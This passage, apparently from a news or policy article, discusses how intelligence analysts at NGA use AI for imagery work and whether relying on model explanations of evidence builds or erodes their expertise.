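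Software may also take over some of the harder work. Kalweit said that analysts welcomed help with detecting change, identifying objects and thinking of alternative explanations, but would object to a machine interpreting the evidence for them. In May 2026 Bredenkamp said that asking what something means is irreplaceable human expertise. But according to CSIS, Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief, has said that large language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. Baker said in June that he was beginning to use AI to help predict the future as well as understand the past.

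Analysts could gain expertise by testing a model's explanations against the imagery, or lose it by accepting them without checking them. NGA could start to find out which is happening by having analysts record how they divide their time among Kalweit's four groups, and by tracking how often they reject or improve on the model's explanations.
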